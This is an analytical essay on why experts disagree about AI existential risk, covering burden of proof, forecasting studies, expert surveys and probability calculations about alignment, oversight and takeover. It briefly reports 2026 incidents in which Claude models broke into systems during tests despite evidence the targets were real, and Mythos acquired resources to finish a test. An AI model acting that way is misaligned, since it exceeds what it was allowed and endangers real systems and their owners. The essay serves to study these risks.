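The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 show both the appeal and the weakness of the argument. They would not have happened without human error in configuring the tests, but the models also had to ignore evidence that their targets were real. How careful testers need to be depends on how a model will behave when they make a mistake.

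### Who has to prove what

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask sceptics for a survival story because they think such stories may be just as speculative as stories of destruction. They conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in survival stories.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's question of how we would survive can help expose assumptions that optimists haven't examined. But a sceptic can reasonably expect that we will survive without knowing how. On their account, we need only one of several protections to hold, and a person may be fairly sure that at least one will without knowing which. Likewise, a doctor can be confident that a healthy patient will recover from flu without predicting exactly how the immune system will defeat it.

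The question also presupposes a reason to expect destruction. Most of us couldn't explain how humanity would survive an invasion by advanced aliens, but that gives us no reason to expect one. Proponents of AI risk therefore have to support their premises before asking sceptics for a survival story. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to do this, and the progress of AI makes the first premise much more credible than an alien invasion.

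Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives a different reason to put the burden on sceptics. The worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to acceptable risk. He thinks any risk AI poses to the whole species should be no higher.

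Taken to extremes, this principle has the same problem as Häggström's calculations with tiny probabilities. Price accepts this but says the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade someone who thinks those experts are badly mistaken, though Price could reply that such a person would have to be extremely sure the experts were wrong.

His principle is about how we should act, and it doesn't make extinction more likely. A doctor can order a heart test while believing the patient probably has indigestion. The comparison with flying also leaves out the benefits of AI, which is why his limit is much stricter than the percentages Jones and Bostrom calculate.

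The amount of evidence we should demand also depends on the proposed response to the risk. Weak evidence of heart disease can justify a test, because little is lost if the patient turns out to be healthy, but it wouldn't justify open-heart surgery. Similarly, little is lost by doing more safety research if the danger proves imaginary. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might delay cures for decades, so its supporters need a considerably stronger case.

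## Which disputes are empirical, conceptual or moral

Someone who says that AI won't be a disaster may be predicting that humanity will survive, or may expect humanity to disappear and think that something better will follow. New evidence about how AI systems behave might change the prediction that humanity will survive, but it might not change the mind of someone who welcomes our replacement.

### A test for sorting disputes

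If two people who disagree about AI risk came to agree about everything that will happen, including which systems people build, what those systems do, and who is alive afterwards, would they still disagree?

If two people agree on what will happen and still disagree, their dispute is either moral or conceptual. Many conceptual disputes are only about a word, which the two people can check by describing the outcome without that word. Suppose one of them calls a comfortable world permanently run by AI a catastrophe and the other doesn't. If they think that world is equally bad, they differ only about how to use the word "catastrophe". If one would fight to prevent it and the other would welcome it, their dispute is moral.

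Other conceptual disputes are about what is possible. Two people could agree about every AI that anyone will ever build and still disagree about whether a very different mind could have existed.

A dispute is empirical if it would end once the two sides agreed about what will happen. They should then ask what observation would settle it and when they could make that observation, because an answer that comes only after a disaster is not much help.

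| View | Would they still disagree? | Kind of dispute | What could settle it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility doubt | No, except about the word "intelligence" | Mostly empirical | Whether AI outperforms experts at nearly everything; some forecasts can be checked by the end of 2027, others around 2050 |
| Motive doubt: which goals are possible (orthogonality) | Yes | Largely conceptual | Mainly argument |
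| Motive doubt: which goals are likely | No | Empirical | How AI behaves when it could gain power; partial evidence now, but perhaps no decisive evidence until it is too late |
| Power doubt | No | Empirical | Tests of hacking, persuasion and robotics now; nobody can safely test a real takeover |
| Alignment optimism | Only about how safe is safe enough | Mostly empirical | Whether repairs made on weaker systems work on stronger ones, with each new generation |
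| Successionism | Yes | Mostly moral, with empirical premises | Evidence about what the successors would be like, but not about what humanity is worth |
| Benefits justify the risk | Yes | Moral and empirical | How much a delay lowers the risk, over a few years; not who may impose a risk on others |
| Objections to the reasoning | Often | About standards of evidence | Partly the record of each side's forecasts, from now on |
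| Distraction Argument | Often | Empirical and moral | Studies of budgets and laws now; not how to weigh present victims against future ones |

Orthogonality, the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is largely a conceptual matter, although an observation could support it. A highly intelligent AI that cared only about counting grains of sand would prove that such a mind can exist. Observing a thousand kind AIs would not rule out that possibility.

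Successionism is mostly moral, but it usually also depends on predictions, for example that the successors will be conscious. That prediction is difficult to classify with the test, because two people might agree about everything an AI will ever say and do and still disagree about whether it feels anything. Their disagreement seems to be factual, but nobody knows what observation would settle it.

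Objections to the reasoning behind the warnings are hard to sort because people can agree about what happened and still disagree about how much concern the earlier evidence justified. If humanity survives the century, for example, one person may say that the warnings were always baseless, and another that they were reasonable and we were lucky.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong have tried to measure which kinds of disagreement are most common. For the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to analyse almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives.

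The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types:

- *factual*: what is or was the case
- *forecast*: what will happen
- *causal*: what leads to what
- *definitional*: what a word means or includes
- *evaluative*: what is good or bad

They also added unstated premises that a guest seemed to rely on. Two models did each task separately, and another compared their answers and made the final decision.

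On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. They then looked for the premises on which the two arguments clashed. They counted a clash as a *root* disagreement if it would remain after the other clashes were settled.

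| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining 4% or so of root disagreements are about definitions. The guests often discussed present and past facts but disagreed over them about half as often as we would expect from the number of factual premises. They disagreed much more often over what will happen and why.

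The models do not seem to be simply missing values, even though people often leave them unstated. The same method found far more moral disagreement in the debate about AI companions, where a third of all clashes were over evaluative premises. For example, guests who agreed that a chatbot made people less lonely could still disagree about whether its company was worth having.

There are better reasons for caution about the 11.1% figure. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover how the models sorted the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that the five types have no separate place for disputes about what counts as good evidence. For example, the models labelled Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof as evaluative, although it has nothing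 to do with morality. The share of root disagreements that are truly moral may therefore be below 11.1%.

Causal, forecast and factual disagreements all count as empirical by this test, and together they make up about 85% of the total. Many of them may not be settled soon, because they are about how a superintelligence would behave and nobody has one to observe.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

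One comparison in *Why They Disagree* uses separate interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable through gradual development. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven clashes between the two men's arguments and treated three as root disagreements.

| Question | LeCun | Yampolskiy | The models' label |
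|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Yes. We will have systems as smart as a cat first and can add safeguards as we go. | No. Systems will keep improving, start to modify themselves and encounter malicious people. | Forecast |
| Can good AI systems repair the damage done by rogue ones? | Yes. Many groups will build AI, and people can use the good systems against the bad. | Not in the worst case, because there is no second chance. | Causal |
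| Does the history of technology show that countermeasures will appear? | Yes. They have followed every breakthrough. | No. People could recover from their earlier mistakes. | Factual |

The other four clashes are about whether step-by-step safeguards are enough, whether developers can reliably make AI obedient, whether better AI is also safer AI, and which analogy fits. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable over decades of adjustments without first having a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy prefers a comparison to a perpetual motion machine. The models classified all four clashes as ones that would disappear if the two men agreed about how gradual progress will be.

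That is doubtful, because Yampolskiy also argues that a program able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could ever be sure how it would behave. He could still believe this if he accepted that progress will be slow.

The question about gradual progress is the easiest of the three to settle, because people can observe how much each new model improves on the last. Exercises in which some AI systems attack a network and others defend it would provide some evidence about whether good systems can protect us from bad ones, but not about whether we could recover from the worst attack. Despite its label, the question about history is not really factual, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about every past invention and still disagree about whether superintelligence is similar enough for the comparison to be useful.

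The analysis also misses a possible moral disagreement. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy do not disagree about values, since both consider extinction unacceptable. But their conclusions can both be true, because people often manage a risk without being able to guarantee safety, as fire departments do. Suppose the two came to agree that the chance of losing control is 2% a century. LeCun might call that manageable and Yampolskiy intolerable. They would then agree about the facts but disagree about how much risk people should accept.

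### Sceptics and worriers in discussion

The podcast study mostly compares people who weren't talking to each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some of their disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion does this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI, and neither side changed the other's views much.

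The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive discussion about AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes eight weeks of work by 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The two groups debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side.

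The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small change came from events outside the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

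In a survey at the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. They also agreed on some important factual questions. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

### Looking for an observation that would settle it

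The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

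Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for two participants, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | About 30 points |
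| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | About 19 points |

Combining the two participants' forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a "yes". At those odds, learning the answer would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by a little over one point on average, or about 5%. An alarming discovery would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow only if nothing alarming turned up and Yael became a little less worried.

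Arithmetic partly explains this result for very confident people, disappointing as it seems for eight weeks' work. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1% or above. If she did, her present estimate should already be higher. Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that better questions may exist.

A question is a crux only if people disagree on it and the answer would change their estimates of the risk. Some questions that divided the groups met only the first condition. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But learning the answer would not change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group.

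People also have to agree in advance on what an answer would mean. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

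### How the forecasts have fared

Most of these questions remain open until 2030, but AI has already solved novel mathematical problems on any ordinary reading of that phrase, most strikingly by proving the local smoothing conjecture. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and the median concerned participant had given it 10%. But participants had also said that it would barely affect their view of the risk. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if it happened.

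Forecasts from the earlier tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems first reached a gold-medal score in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to test results that AI systems later achieved.

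These mistakes weaken the argument that AI will become dangerous only after 2100 because progress is slow. Anyone who relies on that argument should now expect the danger sooner. The sceptics could still be right about extinction, because their estimates also depend on AI's motives and on how hard it is to kill everyone.

It is less clear what the incidents of 2026 mean for the question about METR. Mythos acquired resources, but only to complete a test that did not involve copying itself or avoiding shutdown. METR has since investigated how AI agents behaved in the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, so it is at least gathering evidence from outside the laboratory.

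### Disagreements about timing and evidence

The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes.

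| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures don't add up to 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group expects that if AI goes badly wrong, it will happen this century, whereas the sceptics spread the risk over the whole period. When participants guessed when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This disagreement is empirical, but the sceptics' date is too far away for anyone now alive to check.

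Participants also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both groups were taking an outside view, so advising them to rely on past experience would not lead them to agree.

The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable, and thought it a bad sign that these had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. He has a point, though the same people forecast AI progress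 poorly, which makes their judgement a little less impressive.

For both concerned participants and sceptics, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would be much less worried if several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about those researchers said it would make no difference to them.

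### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Some experts may disagree because they have different pictures of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections from earlier interviews with AI experts.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

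These are tendencies, and many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Those two views are consistent, because people can exaggerate a real danger.

The dispute between the two clusters is partly about what words such as "goal" and "want" mean. Whether AI will try to preserve itself or resist being turned off is an empirical question that developers can test on current systems.

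Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" reasonably well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Reading a short text made little difference to participants' views. Unfamiliarity may explain some casual scepticism, but it doesn't explain the views of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who remained sceptical after a median of 80 hours' work.

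The survey gives only a rough idea of what AI experts think. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and people with strong opinions about safety may have been more likely to reply. Only about ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers.

### Whether the samples miss moral disagreement

All three studies suggest that people disagree about extinction risk mainly because they expect different things to happen. But the studies would probably have reached a similar result even if some people had deep moral disagreements, because none was designed to include successionists.

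None of Field's nine statements is about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. The closest is that some AIs may have welfare we should care about, and 57% of respondents agreed. Respondents' answers to that statement had little connection with their other beliefs. Someone can care about AI welfare without wanting AI to replace us, so we can infer almost nothing about successionism from these answers.

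The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants because they disagreed about a probability, then asked them mostly about probabilities. It also found a moral difference it had not been looking for. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily mind if AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future.

The podcast study's method can hide moral disagreement because it only compares optimists with pessimists. A successionist, who hopes that AI will take our place, might count as an optimist. The models would then never compare her with an optimist like LeCun, although she welcomes an outcome that he considers unacceptable. They would compare her with pessimists, but a few successionists would have little effect on the total. If 5 of the 87 optimistic conclusions were successionist, they would appear in only about 6% of the pairs. In the abstract of an earlier version of *Why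 They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues describe the two sides as having "shared interests" in avoiding catastrophe, which is true of most people but not of successionists.

These studies therefore can't show how common successionism is or how strongly its supporters disagree with everyone else. They are more useful for understanding the much larger group of people who want humanity to survive.

Even within that group, people may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. None of the studies measured this systematically. Some remarks by the sceptics suggest that people can disagree widely about the probability and still agree about policy. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, since both are far too high. People who agree about the risk may also disagree about whether the benefits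 of AI justify it.

### How values enter through definitions

Anyone estimating the chance of a catastrophe first has to decide what counts as one. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction, or a collapse so severe that for a million years the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a comfortable world run by AI, so the many people who would object strongly to such a future would have to leave it out of their estimates.

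One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe partly for this reason, having decided that an AI takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse. From the lower figure alone, a reader can't tell whether the participant had become more hopeful or had come to think one terrible future less likely and another more likely.

The choice of outcomes also affects how much the two groups seem to disagree. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics' median. For the wider list of bad outcomes over the same period, it is less than five times as high, although the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to about 27.

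The wider list also reflects a moral view. It includes a world in which people are miserable, but not one in which they are content and powerless. Someone who values self-government more than happiness would draw up a different list and might arrive at a very different probability, even while expecting the same future.

People can also answer the same question with different disasters in mind. When Field asked about misconceptions of catastrophic risk, one respondent objected to the idea that it comes from rogue AI, and was thinking instead of slower damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Someone with these harms in mind could rate catastrophic risk as very serious and still think AI will almost certainly never wipe us out.

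## How partial doubts combine into one probability

Many people half-believe several objections. Someone might think it fairly likely that AI progress will slow down, that developers will learn to align AI, and that governments will step in if developers fail. To work out how worried this person should be, we have to combine the doubts into one probability. The arithmetic is short, but a small mistake in setting it up can make the answer several times too high or too low.

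### The four-layer calculation

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare their four survival stories to four coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, we toss the second coin, and so on, and AI destroys humanity only if all four land tails. Each coin can be biased. The probability of doom is therefore

P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

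T is a technical plateau, C a cultural plateau (a ban), A alignment and O oversight. The vertical bar means "given that", so each figure is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. For example, the figure for oversight is the chance that people can control extremely powerful AI that no ban has stopped and whose goals are dangerous, rather than AI in general.

The table shows the results for five imaginary people. Each layer's row gives the chance that the layer works if the layers above it have failed.

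| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Doom** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **65.61%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** |

Multiplying probabilities across layers magnifies disagreements about each one. The strong optimist's probability that each layer works is nine times the pessimist's, but the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's.

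Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think it is hard to get the risk below 5%. Suppose you are 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will hold. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so you need more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the total under 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it won't persuade someone like Belrose or Pope, who would consider 75% far too low.

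The strong optimist's estimate of 0.01% has a different problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If there is a 1% chance that the optimist's reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, this possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points, ten times the original estimate.

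### Doubts that succeed or fail together

The moderate optimist needs more than the belief that each layer works half the time. Suppose AI progress will be either gradual or sudden, with an even chance of each. If it is gradual, each layer has an 80% chance of working, because people have time to learn from accidents and test their repairs. If it is sudden, each layer has a 20% chance. Every layer still works half the time overall, but the probability of doom is now

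½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ = 20.56%

This is more than three times 6.25%, and almost all of it comes from the sudden case.

The four-layer formula gives the same answer if we base each layer's chance of success on the failure of the earlier layers, rather than using 50% for all four. If the technical plateau doesn't occur, that is evidence that progress is sudden, which lowers the chance that a ban will work from 50% to 32%. If the ban fails too, the chance that alignment will work is about 24%, and if alignment also fails, the chance that oversight will work is about 21%.

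Real layers probably depend on one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the challenges to their stories "structurally independent", but accept that some challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with people is both badly aligned and harder to control. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates suggests that the best early sign of whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world is whether alignment turns out to be easy.

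Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about oversight. The best way to control a powerful AI may be to use another AI, but that works only if the second AI is aligned. If half of our hope for oversight depends on aligned AI, the chance that oversight works once alignment has failed is 25% instead of 50%, and doom rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If a third of the hope depends on aligned AI and another third on a ban, doom rises to 10.4%. This correction applies to anyone who estimated oversight's chances in general, but not to someone whose 50% already assumed that the earlier layers had failed.

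The same problem arises among alignment techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, the risk stays at 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. For example, developers may refuse to use a technique that makes their product less capable. A fairly unreliable technique can therefore be more useful than a better one if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

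### Fifty objections at 1% each

A reader of Odd anon's taxonomy counted about fifty objections and calculated that if each had only a 1% chance of being true, there was a 39.5% chance that at least one was. Since any one of them is supposed to be enough to defeat the argument for extinction risk, this would be substantial reassurance even for someone who found each objection very unlikely.

The calculation, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, assumes that the objections are independent. If they were all true or all false together, the chance that at least one is true would be only 1%, and if no two could be true at once, it would be 50%. An intermediate case is a 10% chance that conditions are forgiving. If they are, each objection independently has a 10% chance of being true, and otherwise all are false. Each objection still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is true is about 10%.

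The individual figures may also be too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that slightly overestimating many separate possibilities can greatly inflate their total. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between 1% and 0.2%. If fifty independent objections each have a 0.2% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is only 9.5%.

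### Robins's estimate from the Doom Train

Liam Robins debated Shapira at the Manifest conference and then tried to calculate the chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. He assigned probabilities to nine of the eleven Doom Train claims.

| Claim | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI is not coming by 2040 | 15% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
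| 4. Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| 5. People will identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% |
| 9. Peace will follow once someone solves superalignment | 80% |
| 10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |

He left out claim 6, about a manageable pace, because he thought it repeated claim 5. He thought claim 11, about bad reasoning, was true but mostly irrelevant.

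Claims 8 and 9 form a single route to safety, because claim 9 is no help without claim 8. The chance that both are true is 20% × 80% = 16%, so this route fails 84% of the time. Multiplying that 84% by the chances that each of the other claims is false gives a total of about 19%. Multiplying the chances that each claim is false, with 8 and 9 counted as two separate ways to be safe, gives only 3.7%, because the chance that both are false is just 80% × 20% = 16%.

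Robins did not make this mistake. His flowchart gave 30.63%. One way to get close to his figure is to apply claim 9 more widely, since people could also use a naturally obedient AI for war or dictatorship. If every future with a powerful AI that doesn't turn on us has the same 20% chance of going badly, the total is about 31%. Some of those bad futures are dictatorships in which people are still alive, so this total is not a probability of extinction.

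Two of his other claims, 4 and 7, overlap. His 50% for claim 7 includes a 40% chance that AGI will be aligned by default. If claim 4 is true and intelligence brings goodness, AGI presumably will be aligned by default, so claim 4 may already account for 30 of those 40 points. If so, assuming that claim 4 is false lowers the chance of alignment by default from 40% to about 14% and raises the total from 19% to about 29%. No correction is needed if Robins already assumed that claim 4 was false when he chose 40%.

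Robins then multiplied his 30.63% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters think the risk is tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments are carrying on. The result was 2.76%.

He called these numbers *Bayes factors*, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. But a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1, and the three factors reduce these to about 0.04 to 1, a probability of 3.8%.

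The three reasons also overlap. Superforecasters surely know that past predictions of doom have failed, so Robins partly counts that evidence twice. The 0.12% he cites for superforecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's median for its sceptics, not for superforecasters in general. Using only his factor for superforecasters gives about 8%.

These reductions affect his result more than most of the nine probabilities in the table do. Robins writes that before he began, he already believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and he warns readers to be suspicious when a long calculation supports what its author already thought.

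### Carlsmith's six steps and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known calculation of this type is in Carlsmith's 2021 report, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps that would lead to a catastrophe by 2070, each conditional on the steps before it.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant AI systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
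| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still tempting to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The combined probability is sensitive to small changes in the estimates for each step. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it from about 5% to about 12%, yet few people could say why they chose 65% instead of 75%.

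Yudkowsky distrusts estimates of this kind. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won the nomination.

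Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply many stages tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If Trump has won four times, we have probably misjudged him.
- They forget that there may be other routes to the same result.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. Enough stages at 50% or even 80% will make anything look unlikely.

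He also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, but defended the method, saying that businesses use it to predict how many customers will complete a series of steps and that it works much better than guessing the total.

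Kaufman is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. But the result can be wrong if the probabilities are badly chosen, and pessimists can make this mistake too. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and that we can't expect to handle them all at the first attempt. With an independent 95% chance of handling each one, we would handle them all only 29% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because solving one problem may teach us something that helps with the others.

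The survival-story method has the opposite weakness, because each additional way to survive lowers the estimate. Grossi considers a fifth layer for stories nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the probability falls to 0.39%. He concludes that we have no sensible way to choose a number for unknown stories.

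Dung treats survival stories as giving an upper bound on the risk, since people will overlook some ways to survive. Both he and Carlsmith treat arguments like Carlsmith's as giving a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

Comparing the two calculations is a useful check only if they describe the same event. Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but a person could consistently accept both because Carlsmith also counts futures in which people live comfortably under permanent AI rule.

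Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to Dung, accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. You may not think of every reason the friend could stay at home, but you can think of the most likely ones. The comparison is a little generous, since we have no past cases of a civilisation meeting superintelligence to learn from, as we do with people missing parties.

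### The same total, different policies

A calculation can be useful even if nobody trusts its total, because it shows where people disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California in which 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan after a model drew attention to specific assumptions and options. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tool for AI risk in which people enter their own probabilities and see which ones matter most.

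Two people who estimate the same total risk may need different plans. The alignment fan gives a ban a 20% chance and alignment a 50% chance. Suppose a "ban fan" gives a ban 50% and alignment 20%, and agrees about the other layers. Both put the risk at 21.6%. If the alignment fan could raise one of these two chances by ten percentage points, improving alignment would cut the risk to 17.3%, while improving the prospects for a ban would cut it only to 18.9%. For the ban fan, improving the prospects for a ban would cut the risk more. The better choice also depends on how much effort and money each improvement would take, since a layer that is already fairly strong may be harder to improve.

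A policy can also strengthen one layer and weaken another. Grossi worries that an attempted ban could cut off research funding, so people would understand a powerful AI less well if someone built one anyway. Suppose the alignment fan's campaign raised the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% but lowered the chance that oversight works from 40% to 30%. The risk would rise slightly, to about 22%. For this reason, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that when choosing a strategy, the probability of doom *given* that strategy may be more useful than a single overall figure.

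Someone who is 78.4% sure of a technical plateau, but thinks nothing else could save us, also puts the risk at 21.6%. She may see little point in alignment research. But if it became clear that no plateau was coming, her estimate would jump to 100%, while the alignment fan's would rise only to 24%. She therefore has more reason than the alignment fan to watch AI progress closely and to want governments to be ready to stop it.
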